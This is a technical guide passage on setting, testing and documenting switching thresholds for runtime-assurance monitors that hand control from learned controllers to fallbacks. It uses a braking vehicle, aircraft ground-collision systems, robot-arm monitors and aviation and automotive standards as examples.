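After a handover, the monitor needs a condition for returning control to the learned controller. Suppose it returns control as soon as the trigger condition clears, and a vehicle approaches an obstacle at a constant 10 m/s on a dry road while the monitor uses the wet-road threshold. The monitor switches at 26.4 m, and braking begins at 21.4 m. After 0.8 s of braking, the vehicle has slowed to 6.7 m/s and is 14.6 m from the obstacle. The threshold at that speed is also 14.6 m, so the monitor returns control.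 If the learned controller then accelerates, the vehicle crosses the threshold again at the next decision.

To prevent this chattering, engineers can return control only if the learned controller could then drive for a minimum time without triggering another handover, even at full acceleration. In 2 s from standstill, the vehicle would travel 4 m and reach 4 m/s, where the trigger threshold is 7.4 m. Errors in the two distance readings can total up to 2 m, so the return threshold at standstill is 13.4 m. The vehicle in the example stops 8.9 m from the obstacle, so it would stay there until the obstacle moves or a person takes over. With a minimum of 1 s, the return threshold is only 6.8 m, and the learned controller could creep forward. The choice of minimum time depends on whether a stationary vehicle would be a hazard there.

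### Dwell time

*Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (Lu and Mo, 2022) illustrates the effect of a dwell time by simulating a system with two state variables. The fallback takes over when the size of the state (the square root of the sum of the squared variables) reaches 10, and keeps control for t steps. The main controller learns from noisy data while it operates, and in the published trial it learned a control law that made the system unstable.

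Without a fallback, the state grew exponentially. With t = 1, it oscillated around the threshold because the faulty controller regained control as soon as the state fell just below 10. With t = 30, the system switched once and then remained stable. All three simulations used the same random noise, but the results come from a single trial, chosen as representative.

Such a long dwell time helps because the fallback here applies no control and lets the system settle by itself. According to the equations, a state that starts at (0, 10) without noise grows in size to about 21 after four steps, falls below 10 only after 13, and reaches 0.5 after 30. A fallback can therefore make the situation worse before improving it, and a dwell time has to last longer than this phase.

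Lu and Mo also prove that the long-run average cost, which is quadratic in the state and commands, stays finite for any threshold M and any dwell time t, even if the learned controller is unstable. If the learned controller is stable and t is long enough, the extra cost of switching is at most proportional to t^(1/4) × exp(−cM²) for large M, where c depends on the system. Making the dwell time 16 times as long only doubles this bound, while raising M reduces it very quickly.

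*Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (Lu and Mo, 2022) extends the method to systems whose state the monitor cannot measure directly. Its fallback takes over when the two controllers' commands differ by at least M. Lu and Mo suggest finding M and t by trial and error, since no choice can make the average cost infinite. Trial and error suits an industrial process that tolerates temporary deviations, but not the braking vehicle, which could collide even if the average cost is finite. The two commands would also differ during normal driving, because the vehicle's fallback always brakes.

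Neither a dwell time nor a stricter return condition corrects the learned controller, which may repeat the same unsafe command once it is back in control. Neural Simplex, a variant of the Simplex design for neural networks, combines a return rule with retraining during operation, so that the network learns from the commands that caused a handover. It has been tested on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas controller. Retraining can reduce repeated handovers, but it also undermines any threshold calibrated on the old network's behaviour.

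### Computing the dwell time from data

The right dwell time depends on how quickly the system settles, which engineers may not know in advance. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes the dwell time while the system runs. The system passes through several modes with different dynamics, like a patient who receives a series of treatments. An outside authority, such as the doctor, sets the order of the modes and reveals only the next one. The algorithm determines when to switch and how to control the system in each mode.

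If the dynamics are known, the system must stay in a mode for at least

τ = (ln ρ + ln χ − ln α)/(−ln(1 − η))

steps, and never less than one. Here η is the share by which a Lyapunov function is certain to fall per step, apart from noise. The ratios ρ and χ describe how unevenly the Lyapunov functions of the current and next modes weight different directions. The designer chooses α, the fraction to which the expected squared size of the state must shrink between switches, again apart from noise. With ρ = 4, χ = 3, α = 0.5 and η = 0.2, τ is 14.2, so the system has to stay for 15 steps.

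If the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from its measurements and allows for the remaining uncertainty when computing τ. Each time the system enters a mode, the algorithm chooses a learned controller if it has enough data from that mode, and otherwise a fallback known to be stable. The proof bounds the regret, which is the extra cost compared with a benchmark that knows the dynamics. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret grows at most as m^(1/4) × n^(3/4) + b, where m is the number of modes, n is the number of switches, and b is the number of switches into a mode that is costlier in at least some states. Per switch, the first term falls to a tenth of its initial value after 10,000 switches, but the second does not shrink if switches into costlier modes remain a fixed share of the total.

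This theoretical result does not cover emergencies, because the amount of data, rather than a dangerous state, determines when the fallback takes over. In runtime assurance, a minimum dwell time for the learned controller would be dangerous because the monitor would have to ignore a threshold crossing until that time ended. Engineers should impose the dwell time only on the fallback.

### Qantas Flight 72

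An Airbus A330 accident in 2008 shows how a fixed time constant can fail. The aircraft used conventional flight-control software with no learned component. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to a filter for data on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

Three units supplied this angle, and the flight computers normally used the average of the first two. If either of these deviated significantly from the others, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 s. This worked very well against most faults, but one unit began producing repeated spikes, some of them 1.2 s apart. According to FlightGlobal, the computers accepted as valid data a spike that arrived after the memorised value had expired.

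The computers then pitched the nose down at 37,000 feet. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, even though the other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

Airbus developed the system in the early 1990s and did not find the flaw through peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations or tests. According to the ATSB, the developers had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which the flaw affected an aircraft's path, so the filter still met the certification limit for a hazardous failure, but Airbus later redesigned it.

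A confirmation rule can have a similar gap. If the braking vehicle's monitor requires three crossings in a row, a score that repeatedly crosses the cut-off for two checks and drops back on the third will never trigger a handover, even though two thirds of the checks indicate danger. Engineers can look for such gaps by simulating faults that recur at intervals close to each time constant in the monitor.

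## Test the threshold before it is used

Each kind of test exposes only some kinds of error, as the A330 accident showed, so engineers should test a switching threshold in several ways. They should start by checking the derivation, which takes the least effort, because a mistake there would invalidate every later result.

### From the derivation to the whole system

To check the derivation, someone other than its author recalculates the threshold and confirms that it moves in the right direction when each input changes. This would expose the error in the published drone formula, where less frequent checks shorten the switching distance instead of lengthening it. Recalculation also catches rounding errors. The braking vehicle's wet-road threshold is 26.417 m, so a monitor that stores it as 26.4 m could let the vehicle touch the obstacle at about 0.3 m/s. Engineers should round a distance threshold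 up. Recalculation can't show whether the inputs are correct, such as whether the brakes deliver 3 m/s².

The next step is to simulate states just inside and just outside the boundary. With exact readings, the wet-road boundary at 10 m/s is 25.42 m. In the table, the learned controller accelerates throughout the delay. The first two rows use the worst permitted values, and each of the other rows has one value outside its limit.

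| True distance at the start of the delay | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5 m | All values at their limits | Stops 0.1 m short |
| 25.3 m | All values at their limits | Hits the obstacle at 0.8 m/s |
| 25.5 m | Acceleration of 3 m/s² instead of 2 | Hits at 3.4 m/s |
| 25.5 m | Delay of 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s | Hits at 3.3 m/s |
| 25.5 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² instead of 3 | Hits at 4.4 m/s |

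The collision from 25.3 m is the correct result. If the simulated vehicle stopped in time, either the simulation would be too easy or the threshold would be needlessly long. But a simulation that uses the same equations as the derivation tests only the arithmetic and the code. The delivery robot with two fallbacks passed such a simulation and then went far beyond its limit on a real track.

Engineers then inject faults by replacing the network's output with bad commands, such as constant full acceleration, a frozen value, or bursts timed to match the monitor's confirmation time. They should also send commands outside the permitted range because, as the third row shows, the threshold is safe only if some trusted part of the vehicle enforces the 2 m/s² limit. Fault injection covers only the faults engineers think of, and it does not show how often the real network will output bad commands.

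Tests under the worst permitted delay and friction have to set every value to its limit at the same time. If the distance sensor happens to be exact, the unused metre reserved for its error can let the vehicle pass with a delay of 0.55 s or brakes that deliver only 2.86 m/s², even though either value breaks an assumption behind the threshold. Testing slightly beyond the limits is also useful because it shows how serious a small violation would be.

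Finally, engineers run the complete system with its real network, sensors and brakes. Only this test includes interactions that nobody modelled, such as the computer slowing down when it runs the network and the monitor together. Ordinary driving mainly measures false alarms because dangerous approaches are rare, so engineers have to stage those approaches with a soft obstacle on a closed track.

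### Keeping a taxiing aircraft near the centerline

NASA and Collins Aerospace applied several of these tests to the same task. A neural network uses images from a camera on the aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centerline, and a simple controller steers using those estimates. The monitor has to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it needlessly.

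He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, simulated runs from many starting positions and headings, and counted a run as successful if the deviation stayed below a threshold. Almost no runs succeeded at 30 feet, about half at 40, and all at 50. The success rate alone can't determine the threshold, because a looser threshold passes more runs. The threshold has to be based on the runway's width, and the simulations then show which starting positions allow the system to stay within it.

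Each run takes about three minutes because the simulator works in real time, so 3,000 runs would take 150 hours. The researchers' program therefore uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose new runs close to the estimated boundary between success and failure, which locates the boundary with few runs. The share of failures among these runs is not an estimate of the failure rate in operation, because the program selects difficult cases.

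The first simulations were all set at 9 a.m. Varying the time of day showed that a threshold of 40 feet gave a satisfactory success rate only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images from before 9 a.m. were darker than the training images, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow appeared on the runway. In a later study, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) turned such findings into requirements for the monitor. One allows the network to steer only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The afternoon limit looks generous, since they also report that performance drops after 2 p.m.

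The researchers also injected a camera fault, a black square representing dirt on the lens. In most positions it made little difference, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the system fail. A monitor that accounts for these regions can ignore harmless dirt and avoid many false alarms. The regions depend on how the network was trained. A second network performed worse overall but tolerated dirt in some places where the first did not. Neither study reports how often the finished monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm, so the studies are better evidence for the choice of thresholds than for the monitor's performance.

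*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes tests of the monitor at Collins Aerospace using deliberately poor networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. The monitor estimates the deviation independently, from satellite positioning, conventional image processing or motion sensors, and predicts where the aircraft would stop. It can order the aircraft to slow down before ordering a halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft stops less often on the runway. In the demonstrations, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These individual runs show that the mechanism works but do not provide a failure rate.

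### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is about 3/n for large n. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one failure raises the number required considerably.

| Upper bound to show | Trials with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
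|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Engineers have to set the number of trials before testing begins. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good, the bound is no longer valid. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use. A deterministic simulation repeated 3,000 times counts as one trial, and so does the set of 25 or so decisions the monitor makes during one approach to an obstacle. If engineers adjust the threshold after a failure, they have to restart the count.

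Whether a failure rate is measured per needed handover or per hour of driving affects how much testing is required. Suppose the vehicle needs a handover once in 100 hours of driving. If 3,000 staged approaches show that at most 1 in 1,000 needed handovers fails, the rate of missed detections is at most one in 100,000 hours. Showing the same rate by ordinary driving would take 300,000 hours without a failure. Staged approaches therefore take far less testing to check for missed detections, as long as they resemble real ones. They don't measure false alarms, which require hours of ordinary operation to test.

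*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes requirements for a system that would steer light aircraft away from the ground. In cruise, it would allow one nuisance activation in 1,000 flight hours and one faulty activation that creates a risk of collision in 100,000 hours. Showing this by flight tests alone would take 3,000 and 300,000 hours, respectively, without such an activation. The paper's test campaign lasted 61.3 hours, which could not have shown a rate below about 1 in 20 hours even if nothing had gone wrong. LeClair and colleagues therefore consider large numbers of randomised simulations necessary. Simulations can make the upper bound on the rate as tight as engineers like, but that bound applies only to the simulated aircraft.

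### How late the F-16's system may intervene

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, guards against a human pilot's errors rather than a learned controller's, but its switching problem is the same. Its highest-ranked requirement is to do no harm. According to *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), this means the system may manoeuvre only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.

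The Auto GCAS team had to quantify the second requirement, not to impede the pilot. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) explains that excessive nuisance warnings were the main weakness of earlier systems. Designers had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but a height that is plenty in a shallow descent, such as 1,000 feet, is far too little in a steep dive. The team instead used the available reaction time, which is how much longer the recovery could be delayed with the aircraft still just clearing the ground. This measure already accounts for speed, dive angle and the aircraft's performance.

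*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pilots whose comfort in dives set the 1.5 s limit also rated their anxiety at the moment they pulled up. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they had meant to. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery only if it was both timely and aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A gentle recovery has to start earlier, and pilots then regard it as interference. The F-16 rolls level and pulls up at 5 g, whereas certified autopilots in light aircraft generally stay below 2 g. Early flight data from LeClair and colleagues suggest that a choice of several escape routes can partly make up for a gentler recovery.

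The same measure works for the braking vehicle. If the vehicle holds 10 m/s and the monitor switches at 26.4 m, the handover could have happened 0.9 s later on a dry road and 0.5 s later on a wet one. Both values are below 1.5 s, but that limit applies to fighter pilots, so engineers would have to repeat the comfort test with the people who use the vehicle.

#### The flight tests

Skoog's test plan began with a ground simulation of every run. The first dives at smooth terrain left at least 4 s of available reaction time. Selected runs that recreated accidents then reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 s, stopping early if the crew reached their comfort threshold. Control-room staff monitored altitude, dive angle, bank and speed, and could call an abort. Engineers also separately measured the errors in the navigation system, the terrain data and the autopilot, which together determine how large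 the margin must be.

The lowest value allowed in these dives was 1.5 s, so evidence about later recoveries over smooth terrain had to come from simulation. The flights were partly meant to validate that simulation and collect data where the simulation was poor. Other flights tested for nuisance, first in structured manoeuvres and then in freer flying that resembled real missions.

Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that the campaign produced more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. A Lockheed engineer reported that the last flight was low enough to kick up dust from the desert floor and had no nuisance activations. If all 1,600 recoveries succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate for dives like those tested would be about 1 in 530. That is easily low enough for a system designed to prevent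 up to 98% of past accidents of this kind. If there were no nuisance activations in the full 141 hours, that would show only that they occur less than about once per 47 hours.

The results also do not apply unchanged to the system in service. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers adjusted the trajectory predictions and altitude buffers after 2010. They continued flight testing before the system entered service in 2014.

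#### Two error rates from one light aircraft

A study of a related NASA system for light aircraft shows why engineers have to test for both kinds of error. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated a Cessna 172 in more than 60,000 random combinations of speed, attitude, wind and terrain. The system prevented 98.45% of the collisions, and many of the failures occurred near stalling speed in very mountainous terrain. The overall rate does not show that recoveries turning left succeeded less often than those turning right (96.61% against 98.78%). In a separate test, the system also predicted the aircraft's path less accurately in left turns.

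The researchers then tested the system on recorded positions from more than 8,000 real flights around Van Nuys airport in California. It would have intervened needlessly at least once in 34.05% of them, mostly near the airport, for example when pilots practised landings. The researchers had to estimate values missing from the recordings, such as bank angle, and an error in the recorded altitude caused at least one false activation. But the rate is too high for flaws in the data alone to explain. In the simulations, most recoveries also left ample clearance above the terrain, so the system could probably have waited longer.

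LeClair and colleagues, by contrast, described nuisance as low after 53 flights with a version of the same NASA software. Differences in version, settings and flying could explain the disagreement. Replaying ordinary flights is still the better test for false alarms, because it covers far more hours and the pilots did not know their flights would be used to test a monitor. However, a recording cannot show how the flight would have continued after an intervention.

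In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) say that research on ground collision avoidance still does not sufficiently address the nuisance requirement.

### When ignoring the alarm is cheaper

A monitor with low error rates may not reduce risk. LeClair and colleagues propose measuring its effect directly with the risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose 100 collisions would occur without the system. If it fails to prevent five and causes three new ones, the ratio is 0.08. A ratio above 1 means that the aircraft would be safer without the system.

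In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for robots. They tested monitors for two learned controllers that turn camera images and spoken-style instructions into arm movements. The controllers failed 262 of 1,562 simulated attempts at household tasks. The researchers saved the complete simulation state every 8 or 10 steps so that they could return to any saved moment and try a different response, which they did 128,340 times. Before trusting the results, they confirmed that 3,000 restored states reproduced the original movements exactly.

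Whether a state was recoverable depended on the response. In one set of 66 failures, 14 included a moment from which continuing would have succeeded at least about half the time. A scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases its grip if necessary and retracts, raised the number to 33. With a deliberately weakened controller, the same script lowered the number from 51 to 41 of 87 failures. A fallback therefore needs its own test with each controller it serves.

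#### Two misleading figures

The researchers set each monitor's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. One monitor, a neural network that reads the controller's internal activations, had a rate of 26.5% on new data. A likely reason is that the new data included tasks held out of its training. A simpler monitor, which counts the steps since the arm last moved noticeably, had a rate of 7.25%.

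The step-counting monitor also had a high AUROC of 0.979, but most of this came from the length of the runs. Every failure lasted until the time limit of 220 steps, while successful attempts ended much earlier. A score that measured only run length had an AUROC of 1.000. When the comparison used only an early part of each run, matched by task, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.637, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

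#### The break-even rate

To find out whether acting on an alarm beats ignoring it, the researchers assumed that an alarm stops the attempt and starts a new one. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. Stopping a doomed attempt saves time, but stopping a good one wastes a reset and a new attempt. The two balance at the false-alarm rate

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c(T − t)/(Δ + C).

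Here p is the share of attempts that fail, and d is the share of failures the monitor detects. The cost per step is c, the length of a failed attempt is T, and the average time of the alarm is t. Δ is the cost of a needless reset minus the running time it saves, and C is the expected cost of completing the task without a monitor.

For the step-counting monitor and one of the controllers, p was 13.7%, d was 87.9%, T was 220 steps and t was 133. With c = 0.1/97, Δ = 0.944 and C = 0.297, the break-even false-alarm rate is 1.01%. The actual rate was 7.25%, so each completed task took the equivalent of 0.0835 more resets than it would have with no interventions. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

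The real monitors passed on five standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor clearly beat never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. Beating random alarms proved little, because a monitor with its score inverted also beat them. With thresholds chosen to minimise cost instead, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on new data.

Monitors were more useful when failures were common. With a weakened controller that failed in 34% of attempts, the activation-reading monitor reduced the cost slightly. Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but the monitors still showed no benefit with the stronger controllers.

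These results depend on the fact that a failed attempt in the simulation wasted time but broke nothing. Adding a damage term to the same formula shows how sensitive the results are to this assumption. If each undetected failure also caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, and every correct alarm prevented that damage, the step-counting monitor would break even at its actual false-alarm rate. For the braking vehicle, a missed detection means a collision, so a much higher false-alarm rate could be worthwhile. Its engineers can make the same comparison by replaying each recorded approach in simulation with and without the handover, then comparing the total losses.

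## Record each threshold and the reasons for it

After a threshold passes its tests, the monitor's software may contain only the number. An engineer who finds 26.42 can't tell whether it allows for a wet road or includes the monitor's delay. If the vehicle brakes needlessly on dry days, lowering the number to 21.4 will look like a harmless improvement. A threshold record keeps the number together with its derivation, assumptions, evidence and history.

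### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer has to be able to recalculate the threshold and tell when it stops being valid. The record therefore needs to give the value's unit, the direction of the comparison and the two points between which the distance is measured. If the sensor sits 1 m behind the front bumper and nobody corrects for the offset, every reading is 1 m too long, which uses up the whole allowance for measurement error.

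The record should give the source of each assumption and state whether it is a limit or a typical value. A braking rate of 3 m/s² could be the lowest rate in a series of wet-road tests or the average, and a worst-case threshold should use only the lowest. Recording the hazard links the threshold to the safety analysis, so the reviewer can see what harm a wrong value might cause.

The record needs more detail when a threshold is calibrated on data. For the 0.8 m margin from 199 test drives, it would need to give the version of the data set, the 5% failure share, the rank of the chosen score and the version of the learned controller used in those drives. For a cut-off on a confidence score, it would also give the assumed costs of a false alarm and a missed detection, and the expected share of unsafe outputs.

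The record should name related thresholds, because a change to one can invalidate another. It also needs an owner who keeps it up to date and a different person who approves it.

### A record for the braking vehicle

The identifier, job titles and rate of needed handovers in this specimen are invented. The physical values come from the worked example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | BRAKE-01, version 1, approved for simulation only |
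| Value | 26.42 m at 10 m/s (26.417 m, rounded up; "26.4 m" in summaries) |
| Curve | d = 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/6 + 1, with d in metres and v in m/s; the monitor recalculates it every 0.1 s and rounds up |
| Switching rule | Hand over when the measured distance from the front bumper to the obstacle is d or less |
| Hazard | Collision with a fixed obstacle because the learned controller brakes too late or not at all |
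| Fallback performance | Braking at 3 m/s² or more, the lowest rate on a wet road |
| Limit on the learned controller | Acceleration of at most 2 m/s², enforced by a trusted limiter |
| Delay | At most 0.5 s from crossing the threshold to braking, including up to 0.1 s until the next decision |
| Measurement error | Distance reading at most 1 m too long; speed reading assumed exact |
| Derivation at 10 m/s | 5.25 m during the delay + 20.17 m braking from 11 m/s + 1 m error |
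| Operating conditions | Fixed obstacles, speeds up to 10 m/s, level road, wet or dry but not icy; sensor range of at least 26.42 m |
| Calibration data | None; the 1 m is a limit and not a percentile of a sample |
| Test results | In simulation with exact readings and all other values at their limits, the vehicle stops 0.1 m short from 25.5 m and hits the obstacle at 0.8 m/s from 25.3 m, as expected. No track tests yet |
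| Related thresholds | No confirmation time (0.2 s would raise the value to about 30.2 m); return threshold of 13.4 m at standstill |
| Expected use | At most one needed handover in 100 hours of driving |
| Owner and approver | Brake engineer; head of system safety |
| History | Version 1: first issue |

Filling in the fields exposes two gaps that are easy to miss in the formula. The threshold does not allow for error in the speed reading, and it assumes a level road. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking rate from 3 to about 2.5 m/s², which adds about 4 m to the stopping distance. The approver should not release the threshold for road use until someone has set limits for speed error and slope and tested the vehicle on a track.

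### Recalculating a published threshold

A published threshold for drones shows how much readers can check when a threshold's derivation is published with it. Many aircraft broadcast their positions by radio through a system called ADS-B. These reports can be wrong or faked, so a drone that avoids other aircraft has to compare them with data from its own active surveillance sensor. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues) reproduces the limits for this comparison from DO-365B, a standard from the aviation body RTCA.

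The error budget for range has six parts:

- 185 m for the drone's own position
- 185 m for the other aircraft's position
- 69 m for the sensor's range error
- 77 m for delay in the drone's position data
- 185 m for delay in the other aircraft's data
- 145 m for other processing errors

The root sum square of the errors in the budget is 367 m, or about 0.2 nautical miles. The budget also shows that the two delay terms are the distances traveled at 600 knots in 0.25 s and 0.6 s. A reviewer can confirm the total and question its assumption that the errors are independent. If the errors all reached their limits together, they would add up to 846 m.

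The limits for bearing, the direction to the other aircraft, follow from the same 0.2 nautical miles. For a range R, the formula arctan(0.2/(R − 0.2)) reproduces five of the six published limits, from 0.8° at 14 nautical miles to 14° at one. At half a nautical mile it gives 34°, but the published limit is 42°. Torens and colleagues say the calculation is not valid below one nautical mile, but they do not explain where 42° comes from. Using arcsine instead of arctangent would give that value.

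They then translate the requirements into RTLola, a formal language that a compiler turns into the monitor's code. The compiler copies each requirement's identifier into the code, so a reviewer can trace a limit from the standard to the program. The printed example still contains mistakes. It compares a range in metres with a limit of 14 nautical miles, and its inequality points the wrong way, so the alarm would sound when the bearing error is acceptable. A misplaced bracket in the code also changes the arctangent formula. These may be slips in preparing an illustration, but recording each threshold's unit and direction helps a reviewer find errors of this kind.

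### What ASTM and NASA ask for

The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 distinguishes the predefined bounds, within which the whole system is safe, from the trigger threshold, which is derived from those bounds. Crossing the bounds counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system. For the braking vehicle, the bound is contact with the obstacle and the trigger threshold is 26.42 m, so the record needs both. Either limit may be fixed or variable, but the designer has to determine it during design. A monitor that adjusts its threshold in operation would presumably comply only if the designer had set the adjustment rule beforehand.

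To comply with the standard, a designer derives requirements from it, enters them in the larger system's specification, and then verifies and validates them. The designer must also establish coverage by monitors and fallbacks. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the safety margins belong to the risk assessment, which is outside the standard. A threshold and the reason for its margin can therefore end up in different documents, so the threshold record should link them.

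ASTM's standards are voluntary, but a regulator or a contract can make F3269 binding for a particular aircraft. In F3269, "shall" marks what a company must do if it claims compliance, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks an option.

In NASA's recommendations, Brat and Pai recommend deriving a monitor's specification from system requirements and assumptions that experts in the field have validated, and including the results of safety analyses. They also ask for traceability in both directions between this analysis and the monitor's code. A reviewer should be able to trace the collision hazard to the line of code that computes the vehicle's curve, and a programmer should be able to trace the "+ 1" in that line to the sensor's error limit.

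Engineers should also verify that the operating conditions assumed for the monitor match those of actual use, and do the same separately for the fallback, because the two can fail under different conditions. For example, a distance sensor may work perfectly on an icy road where the brakes deliver far less than 3 m/s² of deceleration.

Brat and Pai also want systems to record monitor data for later analysis, such as investigating an incident or spotting early signs of one. They do not specify which data. For the braking vehicle, useful entries would be the measured distance and speed, the threshold and its version, both controllers' commands, and the time at which braking began. Engineers could then check whether the delay stays below 0.5 s.

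Brat and Pai also recommend weighing the cost of a failed response against the benefit of a successful one. They note that a more safety-critical monitor may justify more false alarms, which is a reason to record the accepted false-alarm rate and who accepted it. Most of their recommendations use the word "shall", but they are preliminary, nonbinding proposals meant to inform the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and standards bodies.

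### Parameters in aircraft, cars and reactors

Older standards for safety-critical software already cover numbers that engineers can change without rewriting the program. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, calls a separately managed set of such values a parameter data item. The requirements for this item must describe the set's structure, each element's attributes and, where applicable, each element's value. Engineers must also verify that the file holding the set is correct and complete. For the three most critical of the standard's four main software levels, Torens and colleagues list objectives for tracing code to detailed requirements, and detailed requirements to higher-level ones. Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a means of compliance, and most manufacturers follow it in practice, although it is not a law.

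SAE's ARP6539 covers monitors in flight control systems. Torens and colleagues describe its core as an analysis of monitor performance, covering resistance to needless trips, reaction time and confirmation time. Choosing a switching threshold means trading these off against each other. ARP6539 is a recommended practice, so it is not binding by itself.

In the car industry, Part 6 of ISO 26262 uses "calibration data" for parameter values that engineers apply after building the software. The term therefore covers the vehicle's 26.42 m, even though no calibration set was involved. Their specification must include the purpose, valid values, units and known dependencies on other parameters of these data, and safety-related values need protection against unintended changes. ISO 26262 is also voluntary, although carmakers commonly require it from their suppliers.

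The nuclear industry has the clearest legal duty to give reasons for its thresholds. US regulation 10 CFR 50.36 requires an applicant for a reactor licence to propose technical specifications, including settings for automatic protection, and to summarise the reasons for them. If an automatic safety system fails to work as required, the operator must review the failure and record its cause and the basis for the correction. The regulation is binding, but the setpoint method in Regulatory Guide 1.105 is only one acceptable way to calculate the settings.

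### The FAA's runway-alignment report

An FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard it still is to justify a threshold around a neural network. Its safety argument covers a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway's centerline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a flight management system combines the three results. The researchers assumed the highest assurance level, A, because a failure could be catastrophic.

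Their argument has to establish three properties:

1. **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what the system should do.
2. **Correctness:** the system meets these requirements under foreseeable conditions.
3. **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The third property is difficult to show for a neural network because engineers cannot trace each of its parts to a requirement. Paul and colleagues instead identify how the network could contribute to a hazard, and require a countermeasure for each way, either in the network component or in the system that receives its output. One hazard is that the network gives a wrong estimate for an ordinary image it has not seen before. The component cannot detect this error alone, so the flight management system has to announce a failure when all three results disagree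 for 10 consecutive cycles.

This requirement is the report's only numerical switching threshold, and a reviewer could not check it. Paul and colleagues do not say how large a disagreement has to be to count, how long a cycle lasts or why they chose 10. At 50 m/s, an aircraft covers 50 m of runway in ten cycles of 0.1 s, but 500 m in ten cycles of 1 s. The requirement also does not specify a fallback or what happens when two results agree and the third does not.

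The three networks may also agree on a wrong result, because the report does not require them to differ and they could share a weakness. On test images, the chosen network's mean squared error was four to six times as high at night as in other conditions, and night would affect all three cameras at once.

Paul and colleagues present the redundancy as a simple illustration, so a real design might include the missing values. But their data format has fields for a requirement's rationale and source, and they left both blank for this requirement. A template is useful only if the approver rejects records with empty fields.

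A second threshold, which sets how strictly each network's input filter rejects images unlike those in its training data, has no value. If the filter is too strict, the aircraft can lose all three estimates, and if it is too loose, the networks can produce misleading ones. The report classifies both outcomes as catastrophic, so engineers cannot make the filter safe simply by making it stricter. The report leaves open how to define an abnormal image and how to detect a network's failures in operation. The safety argument has a place for evidence supporting these thresholds, but that evidence does not exist yet. The report is not FAA policy.

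### European guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that would make up much of a threshold record. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a declared operating domain, tests of performance and robustness, control of system versions, and a clear link to the safety assessment. Developers should also show how they selected and labelled their data and whether the data represent actual use, and they need a way to detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. The paper sets no rule for switching thresholds, but a cut-off on a network's confidence would depend on all of this evidence.

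None of this guidance for machine learning is binding yet. EASA published proposed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March but the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

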